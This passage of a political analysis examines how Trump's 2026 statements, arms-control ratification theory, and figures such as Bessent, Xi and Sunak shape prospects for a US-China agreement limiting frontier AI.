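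Experiments support part of the argument. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019) asked Americans to judge hypothetical presidents who tried to improve relations with a rival. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The hawk kept this advantage even when the attempt failed. In later experiments, Mattes and Weeks found that doves had the advantage when people responded to a foreign leader's conciliatory gesture. A hawk may therefore find it easier to persuade his own public but harder to persuade the other country's.

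On AI, Trump has some of Nixon's advantage. If he announced that a limit was necessary, nobody could accuse him of having always been an alarmist. But his approval of chip sales has weakened his reputation as a China hawk, so members of Congress might suspect a commercial motive. The advantage could also only help him win support for an agreement if he wanted one.

### The price a dove pays

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that a dovish president can also win approval for arms control, but has to make concessions to hawks, usually by increasing military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover. By their account, Hubert Humphrey, who lost to Nixon in 1968, could also have gone to China, but he would have had to concede more to hawks than Nixon did.

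In one model of arms control, the president and an expert legislator know whether the rival will keep its promises, but the legislator with the deciding vote does not. A very dovish president would want to cut weapons even if the rival cheated, so the deciding legislator cannot rely on the president's word. An endorsement from a hawkish expert is more convincing, and the president can offer a side payment to get it.

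An endorsement can be convincing even when the president has bought it. Suppose a hawkish senator would endorse a safe treaty in return for $10 billion of new weapons but would want $100 billion to endorse a dangerous one. If everyone knows the president would pay no more than $50 billion, the endorsement shows that the treaty is safe.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. Nixon's 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union and George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed easily. Carter came close to winning approval for SALT II by promising more defence spending, until a series of crises made the concessions he needed to offer too great. Obama's promise to modernise the nuclear arsenal helped New START pass.

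Four cases cannot settle the matter, and the comparison has weaknesses. Bush's treaty had no verification rules of its own and required little of the United States, which may be why no senator voted against it. Nixon made concessions too, since his defence secretary and military chiefs wanted new submarines and bombers in return for supporting the 1972 agreements. Kreps and colleagues deliberately leave out presidents' concessions to military chiefs. They also acknowledge that hawkishness and partisanship can look the same in their model.

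A Democratic president who wanted a limit on frontier training might have to offer Republicans more money for military AI. Under a missile agreement, a president could cut one weapon and build another, but extra money for military AI might pay for the kind of model that the AI agreement was meant to limit. Money for defences against cyberattacks would be a safer side payment than money for larger military models.

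### Trump's statements from September to November 2026

*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in mid-September, two days after the heads of leading AI companies asked the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins.

On 14 September Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". In the full text, which Solender linked to, he found it suspicious that business leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. He complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because US permits were too hard to get, and predicted that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil or the internet.

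He also claimed that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI. China's foreign ministry had criticised the calls for a slowdown that week. But when Xi came to Washington later that month, he said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said his government would watch the technology through the Justice Department, Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. His objection to global control left room for an agreement with China alone.

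Three days later, the White House announced the incident channel and the AI dialogue. The next day, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" its AI work with China's. He explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

On 29 September, hours before signing the accord with six companies, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. In the same remarks, KSL reported, he said that he had discussed AI with Xi and that the United States already worked with China "in so many ways".

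In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same summit, he and Xi reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

### Bargaining, domestic politics or conviction

Trump may have been bargaining, since a president who appears not to need an agreement can ask for more in return for one. Bessent's statement on 16 September, two days after the "hoax" post, that the United States was open to discussing shared risks is consistent with this. But a negotiator who wants a better offer usually has to let the other side know what to offer, and Trump is not known to have named any Chinese concession that would change his mind. He also kept rejecting cooperation after the channel was announced.

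He may instead have been speaking to Americans before the November elections. His message was better suited to investors who finance campaigns against regulation and voters who distrust the UN than to the general public, since 73 percent of respondents in the September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The accord with the companies also let him respond to public concern without a new law. But the election alone cannot explain his position, because he repeated it in Shenzhen two weeks after his party lost both houses of Congress.

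Third, he may sincerely oppose limits on AI. His record has been fairly consistent since the refusal to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025. He has accepted talks, a channel for reporting incidents and a rule about military decisions, none of which slows American companies' research. He has rejected a slowdown, global rules and joint governance, which might slow it. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) likewise describes him as treating AI leadership as a contest with China.

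But Trump does not oppose every limit. In June 2026 his administration made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and it has reportedly held back several unreleased ones. His own government can impose and lift these restrictions as it likes. He therefore seems to oppose something narrower, namely shared limits on development that would bind the United States along with its rivals.

This judgement rests mostly on public statements, and Trump may have more than one motive. His planned meeting with Xi in Miami in mid-December could provide better evidence. If Trump offered to restrict training in return for something from China, his earlier refusals would look more like bargaining.

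### Bessent and the risks of relying on one delegate

Scott Bessent has made the American side of these agreements possible. In *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, Curi and Caputo (2026) quote a senior official who described him and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as "the point guys on China". They also report that private companies trust Bessent and that he helped repair the administration's relations with Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Berkowitz reported that he concentrated on setting up the incident channel before the September summit.

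The arrangement is useful to Trump, who can reject limits in front of American audiences while Bessent works out the details with He Lifeng. It is less useful to China. Putnam argues that governments prefer to negotiate with a head of government because a more senior negotiator can usually offer more side payments and has more goodwill at home. He suggests that a country might even bargain better through "a mere clerk", who has nothing to give away.

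Bessent does more than carry out instructions, but his authority depends on Trump. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent offered to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as well as testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials had heard Trump say in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, so they could reasonably wonder how much of Bessent's offer the president would support if it inconvenienced American companies.

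Bessent also does not control chip exports, which Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department oversees. After Shenzhen he played down their disagreement and said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", AsiaOne reported. If that is true, a Chinese negotiator who wants a concession on chips has to persuade Trump, whatever Bessent thinks.

The Shenzhen understanding is particularly vulnerable because a future official could say that Bessent had misunderstood it. Trump could reduce this danger by stating the rule himself, in words that Xi also uses. A written text and a deputy from another agency would also make the talks less likely to stop if Bessent left.

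### Xi and Sunak as promoters

Xi has publicly promoted cooperation on AI safety. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted him with Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But Xi's public appeals have carried little political risk for him so far. Ordering his army and security ministry to admit foreign testers would show that he was willing to take political risks for an agreement.

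Rishi Sunak took a bigger political risk with the Bletchley summit, which he announced in June 2023 during a visit to Washington. He invited China although several prominent Conservatives objected, including his predecessor, Liz Truss. China attended and joined the declaration but did not take part in the second day's discussions on testing models. Sunak thus got China's signature without asking his critics to accept China as a partner in the most sensitive work.

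All of Putnam's motives could apply to Sunak. His party was far behind in the polls, and a summit let him appear as a world leader, though he still lost the 2024 election heavily. He also wanted Britain to have influence over a technology dominated by American companies, and he had long been interested in the technology industry.

### Separating leaders from circumstances

Other governments were already working on AI when Sunak announced his summit. The G7 had started its own process in May 2023, and the White House obtained voluntary promises from AI companies that July. Some international statement on advanced AI was therefore likely even without him. He probably had more influence on the date, the attention to extreme risks and China's invitation, because another prime minister could easily have decided these differently.

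The cleanest evidence of a leader's influence comes from cases where the leader changes while other conditions stay the same. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. They found that economic growth often changed afterwards, mainly in autocracies. This suggests that Xi's personal views might matter more to AI policy than a British prime minister's, though growth is a very different outcome from a treaty.

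Elections are a weaker test, because the same factors that lead voters to choose a new leader may also change policy. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration after Labour took office, but the United States also refused, under a president with very different politics. This suggests that shared circumstances, such as competition for AI investment, mattered more than either leader's beliefs.

Biden's record limits how much can be attributed to Trump personally. Biden also restricted chip exports, held only one round of AI talks with China and never proposed a treaty limiting AI. Any American president would face senators who distrust Beijing and companies that are ahead of their Chinese rivals. Trump's personal effect is easier to see where Biden did the opposite under similar pressures, as with the reporting rules he set for AI companies, which Trump revoked. Even there, the Republican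 Party accounts for some of the difference, since House Speaker Mike Johnson also thinks strict rules would make the United States lose the race with China.
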